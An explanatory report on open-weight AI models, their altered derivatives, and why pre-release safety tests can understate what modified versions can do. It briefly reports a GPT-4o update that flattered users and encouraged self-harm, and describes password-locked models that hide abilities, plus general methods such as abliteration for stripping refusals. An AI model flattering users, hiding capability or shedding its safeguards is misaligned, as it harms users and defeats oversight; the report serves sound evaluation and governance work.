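# Open-weight AI models and the dangerous capabilities that developers' tests can miss

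## What are open-weight models, and what do safety evaluations test?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that a computer multiplies and adds to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials that an algorithm adjusts during training until the system can predict text and, eventually, write it. Most of what a model has learned is stored in its weights, so anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model.

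Running an open-weight model can require a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Many smaller open-weight models run on a laptop.

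A closed model stays on servers its developer controls. Users reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests.

Developers can release models with different degrees of openness, though. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives examples. Google kept its Flamingo model entirely to itself. Midjourney offers its v7 image model only through a specific application, while customers can send requests to Anthropic's Claude 4 from their own programs. OpenAI also lets customers train GPT-5 for their own needs through an API, without giving them the weights. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight. Developers of fully open-source models also publish the training data and code, and put no restrictions on use.

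People often call any downloadable model "open source", which usually overstates how much the developer has shared. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with a restrictive licence and with code for running the model but not for training it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can rebuild such a model from scratch without the training code and data. This hardly matters for misuse, because someone can alter a model with only its weights. Licence terms also do little to prevent misuse. The paper cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

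There are good reasons to publish weights anyway. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, more than most universities, small companies and poorer countries will ever have to spend on one. Published weights let them study a strong model, adapt it to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and keep sensitive data on their own machines.

### Ways of altering a model

A derivative is an altered version of a released model. The ways to make one differ greatly in cost.

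Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller set of data or tasks. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and for the largest models it takes a cluster of expensive processors and people who know how to run it.

Low-rank fine-tuning is much cheaper. A model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. The trainer leaves each original matrix W alone and learns a small correction to it:

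W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, the trainer adjusts only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. The 8 is called the "rank". The correction fits in a small file that people can share separately from the model.

Merging combines the weights of two or more related models, in the simplest case by averaging them, and needs no training. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model takes less memory and runs on cheaper machines. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, used an 8-bit version of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It chose that version because Z.ai seemed to serve it to users. To check that quantisation had not made the model much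 worse, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

In distillation, someone trains a second model on the outputs of the first. The second model has its own weights and can be much smaller. Direct editing changes chosen weights without further training. For example, pruning deletes some weights, and "abliteration" suppresses the internal activity associated with refusing a request.

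*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which each of these techniques weakened a model's safety. Most people who use the techniques have harmless aims.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect that skilled developers with a single machine can do low-rank fine-tuning and some editing, and that professional teams can do full fine-tuning. They assume that ordinary users don't modify weights at all. Ordinary users can still get a model without safeguards, because one capable team can remove them and post the result for anyone to download.

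### Capability, willingness and safeguards

A model may decline to do something it can do. Capability here means the most a model can do with good prompts, suitable tools and enough computing time. Willingness is shorthand for how often it complies with users' requests. Developers reduce a model's willingness to do harm through refusal training, which teaches it to turn down certain requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them can remain in the weights.

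GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking-related requests that CAISI gave it. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building exploits (working attacks on a software flaw) without the malicious framing. Someone who saw only the refusals would have badly misjudged what the model could do for an attacker. Conversely, a model that never refuses may be harmless because it isn't good enough at the task.

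Some safeguards, such as refusal training and filtering of the training data, shape the model's weights. Refusal training trains the model to decline certain requests, whereas data filtering limits its capabilities by removing material, such as texts on dangerous viruses, before training starts. Other safeguards operate outside the model, including filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring for suspicious use, identity checks, and bans on abusive accounts.

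A user of a closed model faces all of these safeguards at once. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave the safeguards around the model switched off, a step Casper and colleagues call trivial, so only those in the weights remain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

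### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Evaluators start from a threat scenario that specifies who might do harm, with what resources, and how. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that most developers that publish safety policies worry about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Because evaluators can't carry out the scenario itself, they need tasks that stand in for it.

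*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a fairly typical evaluation. Kimi K3 played an attacker who already had a foothold in a company's network. The task, "The Last Ones", used a simulated network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The agencies gave the model ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It reached step 17 on average and completed the path once.

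The agencies concluded from this that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weaker evidence of what the model could do against well-defended networks.

A score like this depends on elicitation, which is the effort evaluators put into getting a model to perform as well as it can. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt format that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. More attempts, a larger token budget, better tools or some fine-tuning can also raise a score. AISI said it had made no special effort at elicitation in its own tests of open-weight models, and thought it had probably underestimated them slightly.

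Safety evaluations also use methods other than automated tasks. In red-teaming, experts probe the model for weaknesses and adapt their approach as they go. In an uplift trial, evaluators compare how well people do a task with and without the model. This measures more directly how much the model could help someone cause harm, but it is slow and expensive.

To compare models across many tests, CAISI borrows a method from exam design, item response theory. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the probability of success is

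p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then finds the values that best fit all the results. For its overall capability chart, those results came from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. On the published scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a 50% chance would become 91%.

The last steps are to apply a threshold and decide whether and how to release the model. Many large developers have published policies that set out which measures they will take if a model reaches a given capability. These measures can be extra safeguards, access for verified users only, or no public release. Anthropic chose not to release its Mythos model publicly because of the model's hacking ability. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues propose sorting releases into three zones: publish the weights, restrict or stage the release, or suspend it. They would also set the threshold for a dangerous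 capability lower than for a closed model, because the developer has fewer ways to limit the damage after release.

The people who test a model often don't decide whether to release it. The Kimi K3 assessment included no threshold. It came out on July 23, 2026, a week after Moonshot opened the model to users and four days before the company's deadline for publishing the weights. Moonshot has since published them.

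### Who tests, and with what access

Developers, government institutes and the contractors who work for either do most of this testing on behalf of everyone else. The term "central evaluator" covers all three. Developers have the most access because they hold the weights, the training data and earlier versions of the model, and can test it with or without safeguards.

AISI is a British government organisation set up in 2023. It works with AI companies to fix vulnerabilities before a model is widely used, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the US Department of Commerce. In May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers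 often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do.

The wider US system is less clear. A government order asks companies to share previews of powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The testing framework is voluntary, and the administration has declined to release key documents about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

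An institute doesn't need an agreement to test an open-weight model once the weights are public. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, and ran it on its own servers. Testing can be harder before the weights are published. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 at that stage because of how it was hosted.

An evaluator who has the weights can also alter the model and test the result. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends this for open-weight releases, on the grounds that prompting a model and reading its answers can't measure the risk from modification. Evaluators don't always do this. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its refusal training in place. It described its safeguard results as a lower bound because they measured how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts alone.

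### What a developer can do about a fault

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month, whose release the company cannot undo.

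The developer of a closed model can patch it for all users at once, watch for misuse, ban accounts or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it. The developer also can't see what people do with their copies or stop anyone from using them. It can ask hosting sites to take the weights down, which AISI thinks can still slow their spread. But existing copies keep working, so the developer can't undo the release, whereas it could have reversed a decision to keep the model closed.

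This permanence is useful to a hospital or research group that builds on downloaded weights, because no company can change or discontinue the model. Publication also lets many more people look for faults, though Bengio and colleagues caution that they are not guaranteed to find them. Closed weights could also be stolen, and the thief would be just as free to remove the safeguards, although no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

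The developer of an open-weight model has to do most of its safety work before release, when most of the versions people will use don't exist yet. Developers and institutes test particular weights with particular settings, but other people will then fine-tune, merge, compress and edit those weights, some of them to remove the safeguards. This leaves open how far the results of testing one model apply to its derivatives.

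## How many altered versions exist, and can anyone track them?

Nobody has a complete count of derivatives, because the people who make them don't have to register or even upload them. The best evidence comes from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing weights. It listed 2.96 million public model repositories in August 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the platform's mid-year report. A repository is a set of files with its own page, and usually holds one version of one model. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counted 2.14 million in a snapshot from October 2025.

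The share of these that are derivatives is harder to determine. Xu and colleagues found 1,033,781 links between a model and a parent. Each model with an identified parent has at least one link, and a merged model has several, so at most 48% of the repositories had an identified parent. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that over 60% of models on the platform have no documented parentage. Some of those are original models, and an unknown number are derivatives whose makers left the field blank.

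### Which models people alter

People who make altered versions most often start from Qwen, a family of more than 460 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The derivative counts below come from Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research. The download figures also come from Hugging Face, as reported in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), an article from CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body.

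| Base models from | Derivatives on Hugging Face | Downloads from Hugging Face in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 151,448 | 2.045 billion |
| Google | 82,506 | 418 million |
| Meta | about 58,000 | 227 million |

(The August report gives Meta's derivatives only as a ratio: Qwen has 2.6 times as many.)

Users added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, or roughly 40,000 in all. The total number of Qwen derivatives depends heavily on what one counts. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Alibaba's own figure is over 300,000, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026).

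Many of these derivatives are smaller copies. GGUF is a file format for running compressed models on ordinary computers, and by August the platform held 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models. Qwen's developers had published 54. Volunteers and small groups made the rest, so someone who runs Qwen on a laptop is probably using a file that Alibaba didn't make. A faithful compressed copy should behave much like the model Alibaba tested, but a version trained on new data may not. The headline totals include both kinds.

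### Where the models come from and where people use them

Until 2025, American companies supplied most of the popular open-weight models. Lambert and Brand (2026), who track about 1,500 of the main models, found that Chinese models overtook American ones that summer and then widened their lead. In the year to March 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, more than any other country's. Baidu published nothing there in 2024 but more than 100 repositories in 2025. Chinese models are cheap and easy to adapt. The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only a few months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

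Hugging Face reports that people mostly use models made in their own region, partly because developers want a model that handles their own language well. But developers also adapt many models from other countries. The AI Wire reports that American organisations based most of their 2026 releases above 100 billion parameters on Chinese models. Alibaba also offers Qwen through its cloud service to companies in Southeast Asia and Africa.

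No one can track in detail who adapts which models, or where. About half of all downloads over the past four years were of models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear home country.

### Versions with the safeguards removed

Some uploaders advertise, usually with the word "uncensored", that they have removed a model's safeguards. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models advertised this way on Hugging Face in September 2026. Other users had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, adding about 8,300 copies. Together, the originals and copies made up around 0.4% of the platform's repositories.

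Chinese base models account for 38% of the uncensored repositories, close to their 41% share of downloads. These figures provide no evidence that people single out Chinese models for uncensoring, although repositories and downloads measure different things.

The repackaging matters because a copy survives if the platform removes the original. Many users also never visit the original page. Among the applications the study found that use uncensored models, 43% had documentation that mentioned Ollama, a program that downloads models and runs them on the user's own machine. Only 14% mentioned a direct download from Hugging Face.

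The count of 3,471 is a poor estimate of how many dangerous models exist. People use uncensored models for sexual fiction as well as for hacking tools. Anyone who removed a model's safeguards for a serious attack would have little reason to publish the result labeled "uncensored".

### What download counts leave out

Downloads are a bad measure of how many people use capable models. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads from Hugging Face, and those above 100 billion account for 1%. One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, recorded 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. It turns text into lists of numbers for search engines and similar software, and it can't write text.

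Hugging Face acknowledges that automated systems inflate download counts, particularly for small models. A company's testing software may download the same file every time an engineer changes a line of code. The counts can also be too low, because one person can download a file once and copy it to a thousand machines.

Hugging Face's figures also omit downloads from other platforms, such as China's ModelScope. Alibaba counts more than 3 billion Qwen downloads across all platforms, but the period they cover is unclear. Rai reports that they came within six months, while CCPIT calls them a cumulative total.

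Once someone has the file, the platform can't track whether they ran the model, altered it, passed it on by hard drive or deleted it. The statistics therefore leave out altered versions kept private, whether by a hospital or a criminal group.

### Tracing a derivative to its parent

The simplest way to trace a model is to read what its maker wrote. A Hugging Face model page has an optional "base model" field, which nobody verifies. Xu and colleagues read that field first, then searched the page's text for phrases such as "fine-tuned from" and its title for endings such as "-GGUF". They checked each name they found against their list of 2.14 million models and discarded any name that wasn't on it. They then labelled each link by type, such as fine-tuning, merging or quantisation.

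GPT-5 read 417 of the pages as a check on the method. The two agreed 94% of the time on a measure that counts both missed and false links, but the method did worse on pages with no parent, correctly reporting none for 69% of them. This check measures only how well the method reads the pages, because GPT-5 would also miss a parent that an uploader lied about or left out.

The weights are harder to fake. Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights and usually changes them only a little, whereas two models trained separately start from different random numbers and end up with weights that don't match. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a test based on this difference. Training gives even unrelated models of the same design a similar overall pattern, so the researchers first subtract that pattern. They then compare what remains in the two models and check the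 resulting score against scores for pairs they know to be unrelated.

In benchmarks of the test, every fine-tuned, pruned or quantised descendant scored higher than every unrelated model, as did descendants with a low-rank correction folded into their weights. In a case study of public models built like Meta's LLaMA-2, the test correctly identified three related models and seven unrelated ones.

Their score is symmetric, so it shows that two models are related but not which came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) uses geometry to identify the parent. Suppose two people separately fine-tune a parent with weights W, producing W + a and W + b, where a and b are unrelated changes of equal size. From the parent, the two children lie in directions a and b, which are at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. From the first child, the parent lies in direction −a and the other child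 in direction b − a. Both directions include the step back to the parent, so the cosine is about 0.71. The method therefore picks the model with the lower cosine as the parent. Real changes are messier, since people often fine-tune for similar purposes.

Bin Adil and Aamir save effort by comparing only a sample of each model's weights, which they call a fingerprint. They tested 15 real models against eight possible parents. Of the 120 pairings, 13 matched a model with its true parent, and the system identified all 13 with no false alarms. That is an excellent result on a very small benchmark. Running such a system over three million repositories would require far more comparisons, each with a chance of a false match.

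All of these methods need the weights, but *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a method that can work on a model behind an API. A tester gives the model some text and records how much probability it assigned to each successive word. Fine-tuning makes a model unusually good at predicting its own training examples, and models derived from it inherit some of that advantage. If the tester has examples that a suspected parent was trained on, and the model predicts them unusually well, that suggests it descends from that parent. The method recovered family structure across 25 model trees, but many APIs don't provide the probabilities it needs.

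A developer could also watermark a model's weights in advance, by adding a deliberate pattern or training in a reaction to a secret input, and later check a suspect model for it. This differs from a watermark in a model's text, which is meant to show that a machine wrote the words. Xu and colleagues list provenance signatures in weights among several promising but "technically nascent" tools. A watermark would have to survive later changes to the weights, and would help only with models whose developers had added one.

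### What defeats tracing

Merging makes tracing harder, because a merged model has several parents and may resemble none of them closely. It doesn't always succeed in hiding them. In a simple merge, the new weights are a weighted average of the old:

W = α₁W₁ + α₂W₂ + …, where the α's add up to 1

An investigator who has fingerprints of the right parent models can find the merge proportions (the α's) by ordinary least squares. Bin Adil and Aamir recovered the proportions of one merge to within 0.011 of the published values, but they knew which models to consider. The problem is much harder if someone merges in a private model or trains the merged model further.

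Distilled models are harder to trace because they don't inherit the original's weights, so a weight comparison has nothing to match. Thakur and Khoury's test groups them with unrelated models. This is correct, since the models don't share weights, but the test can't help a safety evaluator find where a dangerous ability came from.

An uploader can easily hide a model's origin by renaming it and leaving the base model field empty. A more skilled person can reorder the units inside a layer, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. The model then gives exactly the same answers, but its weights no longer line up with the parent's, so an investigator who compares them position by position has to undo the reordering first. If the model is never uploaded, no method can trace it.

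A family tree is also limited to showing which models probably resemble each other. Evaluators can't tell from it what a model can do, so it is most useful for deciding what to test.

### Do restrictions on use survive?

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that attribution and accountability weaken each time someone modifies a model and uploads it again. In a related study, Xu and colleagues identified 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses, such as surveillance or malware, and checked whether those restrictions were still visible in 133,812 descendants, up to ten steps removed from the originals.

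The share of descendants with visible restrictions fell by about 41% with each step of descent, a half-life of 1.31 steps. Starting from 100%, about a fifth would still have them after three steps. The loss was similar in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

Xu and colleagues also asked how often an outsider could work out a model's status. They treated a model as undecidable if its own licence or an ancestor's was missing or unrecognisable, or if a merge combined conflicting licences and the public record didn't settle the conflict. Only 38% of direct derivatives were decidable. The share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then dropped to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because it is the first at which the share falls below 20%.

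The 20% cut-off is a judgment call, although cut-offs of 10% and 30% give nearly the same horizon. The figure for direct derivatives probably matters more, because most derivatives are within a few steps of an original model, and the records are already poor at that distance.

Openness alone doesn't seem to explain the loss. For comparison, the researchers looked at PyPI, a public library of Python software where each package lists the others it depends on in machine-readable form. A score for licence strictness started at 1.00 for packages with strict sharing terms, fell to 0.42 within two steps, then roughly levelled off. The comparison is loose because the two measures differ, but it fits the researchers' explanation that a derivative inherits its parent's abilities automatically, while someone has to retype the conditions.

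The finding matters for safety because warnings and test results usually appear in the same kind of document as the licence text, and each new uploader can leave that document out. A missing licence doesn't itself make a model more dangerous, and the legal duties still apply without the text.

Xu and colleagues also simulated rules that a platform might impose. When models without a licence inherited their ancestors' terms, the horizon didn't move until the platform enforced the rule in more than half of cases, because many family lines have no usable licence to inherit. Requiring every model to declare a licence, with a restrictive one as the default, worked better. At 75% enforcement, this rule moved the average horizon to about 20 steps, though individual runs ranged from 8 to more than 30.

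### Platforms and monitoring

Hosting platforms are the only organisations that see most public derivatives, but many of their measures depend on the uploader. *Policy or Community?* (2026) describes the main measures as platform policies, plus model cards (the pages that describe models) and checklists meant to make creators consider possible harm. In one of its examples, a creator may have meant a derivative only as an experiment, but once it was on Hugging Face, anyone could use it for harassment.

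Platforms can also restrict access to a repository or take it down, but the average uncensored model has 2.4 repackaged copies, which would also have to be removed. The position paper *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes additional measures for developers and platforms, but acknowledges that these measures would need technical means of detecting misuse and robust enforcement.

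Government guidance on monitoring barely addresses this problem. In March 2026, CAISI staff published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants in total. The report covers monitoring AI systems in use, such as checking whether they still work as intended and whether attackers can exploit them, but it explicitly excludes the spread of models.

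This kind of monitoring only works if the operator wants to do it. A hospital that runs its own derivative can log errors and watch for drift, but a criminal won't do this. One workshop participant called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Another pointed out that people can fine-tune models to produce child sexual abuse material, and that many organisations don't monitor for this.

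Participants also asked who should do the monitoring, which Rao and colleagues list as an open question. Incident reports could fill some of the gap, but each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria, and participants complained that these reports depend heavily on what reaches the news.

### The odds of finding a dangerous version

A central evaluator could skip the records and test derivatives directly. An invented example shows how hard this would be. Suppose there are a million derivatives and 1 in 10,000 has some dangerous ability, so that 100 dangerous models exist. The evaluator picks n models at random. If p is the share that are dangerous, the chance of finding at least one is

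1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, the chance of finding at least one dangerous model is 9.5%. About nine times out of ten, an evaluator who tested a thousand models would find none of the hundred dangerous ones available. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the evaluator would have to test about 30,000.

Targeting suspicious models helps a great deal. Suppose testers select 20,000 of the million models using easily checked clues, such as a page that advertises removed safeguards, a parent model that was already good at hacking, or training data about malware. If this group contains 40 of the 100 dangerous models, the rate within it is 1 in 500, and testing 1,000 models from it gives an 86% chance of finding at least one dangerous model.

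Lineage tracing can let the same budget cover more models, because an evaluator who recognises 20 repackaged copies of one model can test it once. The actual number of openly uncensored models is also fairly manageable, since a thousand tests would cover 29% of the 3,471 originals.

But finding one dangerous model is much easier than finding them all. In the invented example, the targeted search would find two of the hundred on average. Sixty of the hundred are outside the suspicious group, so testing within that group can't find them. Models whose makers hide what they have made are especially likely to be among those sixty.

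These odds also depend on the test recognising every dangerous model it is run on. If it catches only half of them, the chance of finding at least one drops from 9.5% to 4.9% with random sampling, and from 86% to 63% with targeting.

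## Why can tests of a released model miss what altered versions can do?

Evaluators can't test every altered version of a model, so they mostly test the released one and use the result to judge what other people could do with the weights. A high score on a dangerous task is a reliable warning, but a low score is much weaker evidence of safety.

Suppose an evaluator tries several elicitation methods on a model with weights θ, such as different prompts, agent software and token budgets. Write S(θ, e) for the score with method e. The evaluator reports the best score:

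reported result = max S(θ, e), over the methods e that the evaluator tried

People who download the weights can also change them. For someone with budget B, using the techniques known at time t, what matters is

worst case(B, t) = max S(a(θ), e), over every alteration a and method e that is affordable at B and known at t

Someone who downloads a model can use it unaltered and can usually copy the evaluator's methods, so they can usually match the reported result. They can also alter the weights, which may make the model more capable. The reported result is then a lower bound on the worst case.

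In a hypothetical example, an institute treats a score of 50 on a hacking test as dangerous. The model scores 22 with simple prompts and 35 with agent software, so the institute reports 35. After release, someone trains the model on 500 worked examples and it scores 55. The institute measured the released model correctly, but its result didn't rule out a dangerous score after further training.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make the same point about evaluations in general, that they can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds. Tse and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to assess the "upper envelope" of what the weights allow, and say that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds". Strictly speaking, simulated tampering also gives a lower bound, because the evaluator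 tries only some of the possible alterations, but this bound should be closer to what the weights allow.

The argument matters most when the attacker's budget B is between two extremes. If B is too small to cover the evaluator's own methods, the reported result may exceed what a downloader can achieve. If B is unlimited, the release hardly matters, because someone with far greater resources could train a separate harmful model, as *Gradient Immunity* (2026) points out. The attacker chooses a budget between these extremes after release, so *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tracks how harmful a model becomes as training continues, instead of reporting one stopping point.

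Test scores must also be accurate, because an inflated score can't serve as a lower bound. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an automated judge counted 40% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, while a human reader found no usable harmful content in any of the answers.

The worst case concerns the most dangerous altered version of a model, but a typical altered version may be less capable than the original. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), fine-tuning models on worked maths solutions lowered their scores on six unrelated benchmarks by 4–8 percentage points on average.

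### Where the argument comes from

Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) raised an early version of this concern in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*. They expected fine-tuning to become cheaper, which would put harmful uses within reach of smaller groups. They also expected people to share the cost by training across many machines or combining models they had trained separately. More models would then need testing, but testing was slow and required expensive experts. Some developers might also be anonymous, and even a dedicated testing organisation might not keep up.

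They made fairly cautious claims about the scale of the danger. Their main example was a chemical attack, and they noted that the models of 2023 didn't seem to help with one. They also thought cheaper fine-tuning would help defenders and let volunteers adapt models to minority languages that a central developer would never get around to.

Toh and Jain wrote in 2026 that "evaluation does not transfer to derivatives", meaning altered versions of a model. A model can pass its tests even though some of its derivatives would fail them, and nothing ensures that anyone tests those derivatives before people use them. Their evidence is mostly about safety training, which they say people can remove with a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars. That is good evidence that a model's refusal rate doesn't transfer to its derivatives. It is harder to say whether a measured capability transfers,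 and the answer depends on where the derivative's extra ability comes from.

### Abilities behind refusals

In the simplest case, the released model can already do the task but refuses to. A central evaluator can find most of these abilities before release with little effort, by testing a version without refusal training.

Testers may miss a capability if they only prompt the model. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) discusses experiments with "password-locked" models, which researchers trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, so a tester without the password sees a weak model. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovers the locked ability. According to the paper, fine-tuning can expose things that no behavioural test of the unchanged model can, because it produces a different model.

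### Abilities that need only a little training

Sometimes a model tries a task and fails, but succeeds after modest training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, warn that a latent ability can look identical to an absent one beforehand. They separate the two by measuring how much information the model absorbs from its training examples:

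EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's error, in bits, on example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average error on new examples. Suppose two models both start with an error of 3 bits and finish at 1. One improves steadily over 10 examples and absorbs about 10 bits, while the other needs 10,000 examples and absorbs about 10,000 bits. The first model mostly had the ability already, and the second had to learn it. Their scores before training were the same, so an evaluator has to train them to tell them apart.

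Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ask how short a program can be and still get a given model to perform well on a task. The program can contain training data, a small weight correction or a prompt. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough, about the size of one photograph. Finding a short program proves that the ability is easy to reach. But no general procedure can compute the shortest possible length, so a failed search doesn't rule out that a short program exists.

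A central evaluator can afford each training run, but trying every combination of settings is expensive. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put typical fine-tuning costs below 1% of the cost of the original training. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing "computationally prohibitive". The settings they list include the learning rate, the number of steps, the training algorithm and the choice of data. Five options for each of six settings would already require 15,625 runs to test for a single dangerous skill. An evaluator who tries the most likely combinations will probably find the abilities that are easiest to unlock, but may miss others.

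### Abilities that need specialist or private data

Further training can also give a derivative information that its parent lacked. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) say that training elicits an ability when it makes the model more reliable at something it could already do in practice. Training creates an ability when it expands what the model can do in practice, for example by adding new information. That information might be unpublished laboratory results or a private collection of software exploits.

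A central evaluator can hire specialists and build a substitute dataset from public material, but this costs much more than removing refusals. A government institute may also have access to classified material. Neither option helps when the owner of the data keeps it secret, so evaluators cannot find some of these abilities before release.

There are reasons not to exaggerate this problem. Donoway and colleagues expect the barrier to be higher and more predictable when a model has to learn an ability from scratch. Someone who has rare and dangerous data already has much of the dangerous knowledge, so the model may add less. However, Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle getting the training data is.

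### Abilities from tools, software and other models

People can make a system more capable without changing the model's weights. Riegler and colleagues cite a study that tested the same model with different "harnesses", the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Success on 89 computer tasks ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on the harness. Documents can also make a system more capable. Casper and colleagues describe a model that had little knowledge of biological threats because its developers had filtered its training data. It could still answer questions about them when someone supplied a textbook or paper containing the answer.

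A central evaluator can test a model with the best public tools and documents, which takes mainly engineering time. But it can't test the model with private tools or in every combination. Chan and colleagues describe merging a model fine-tuned for a language with one fine-tuned for a task, to get a model that does the task in that language. A thousand fine-tuned models make 499,500 possible pairs, and none of those models exists before the original model is released.

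Riegler and colleagues built a pipeline around a very small model (1.2 billion parameters) that found all nine flaws they had planted in a program. Without the handcrafted parts of the pipeline, the model couldn't trigger a crash from any of the nine. Conventional analysis tools accounted for almost all of the pipeline's success, and those tools would exist whether or not anyone released the model.

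### Abilities that arrive later

Some techniques don't exist yet when a developer publishes the weights. Davidson and colleagues reviewed methods for improving a finished model and expressed each one's benefit as a "compute-equivalent gain":

gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that training an equally good model without the method would have taken five times as much computing. Most of the methods had gains above 5 on the benchmarks where people had tried them, and some had gains above 20. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks and needed no extra training. The researchers calculated these figures from other people's results and had little confidence in any single one. Many of the gains were specific to one kind of task.

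Evaluators can't try methods that haven't been invented yet, so Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. Any choice of buffer size is a guess, because the right size depends on future research.

Cheaper computing is easier to anticipate, because evaluators can pay now for the amount of computing that ordinary users will be able to afford in a few years. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. The Last Ones is the simulated network attack that AISI and CAISI later gave Kimi K3. AISI also estimated that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to roughly 14 hours.

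Even government tests can give a model too few tokens to finish a task. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that in a joint exercise by several national institutes, one model reached its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. It may have failed some of those tasks only because the test ended too early.

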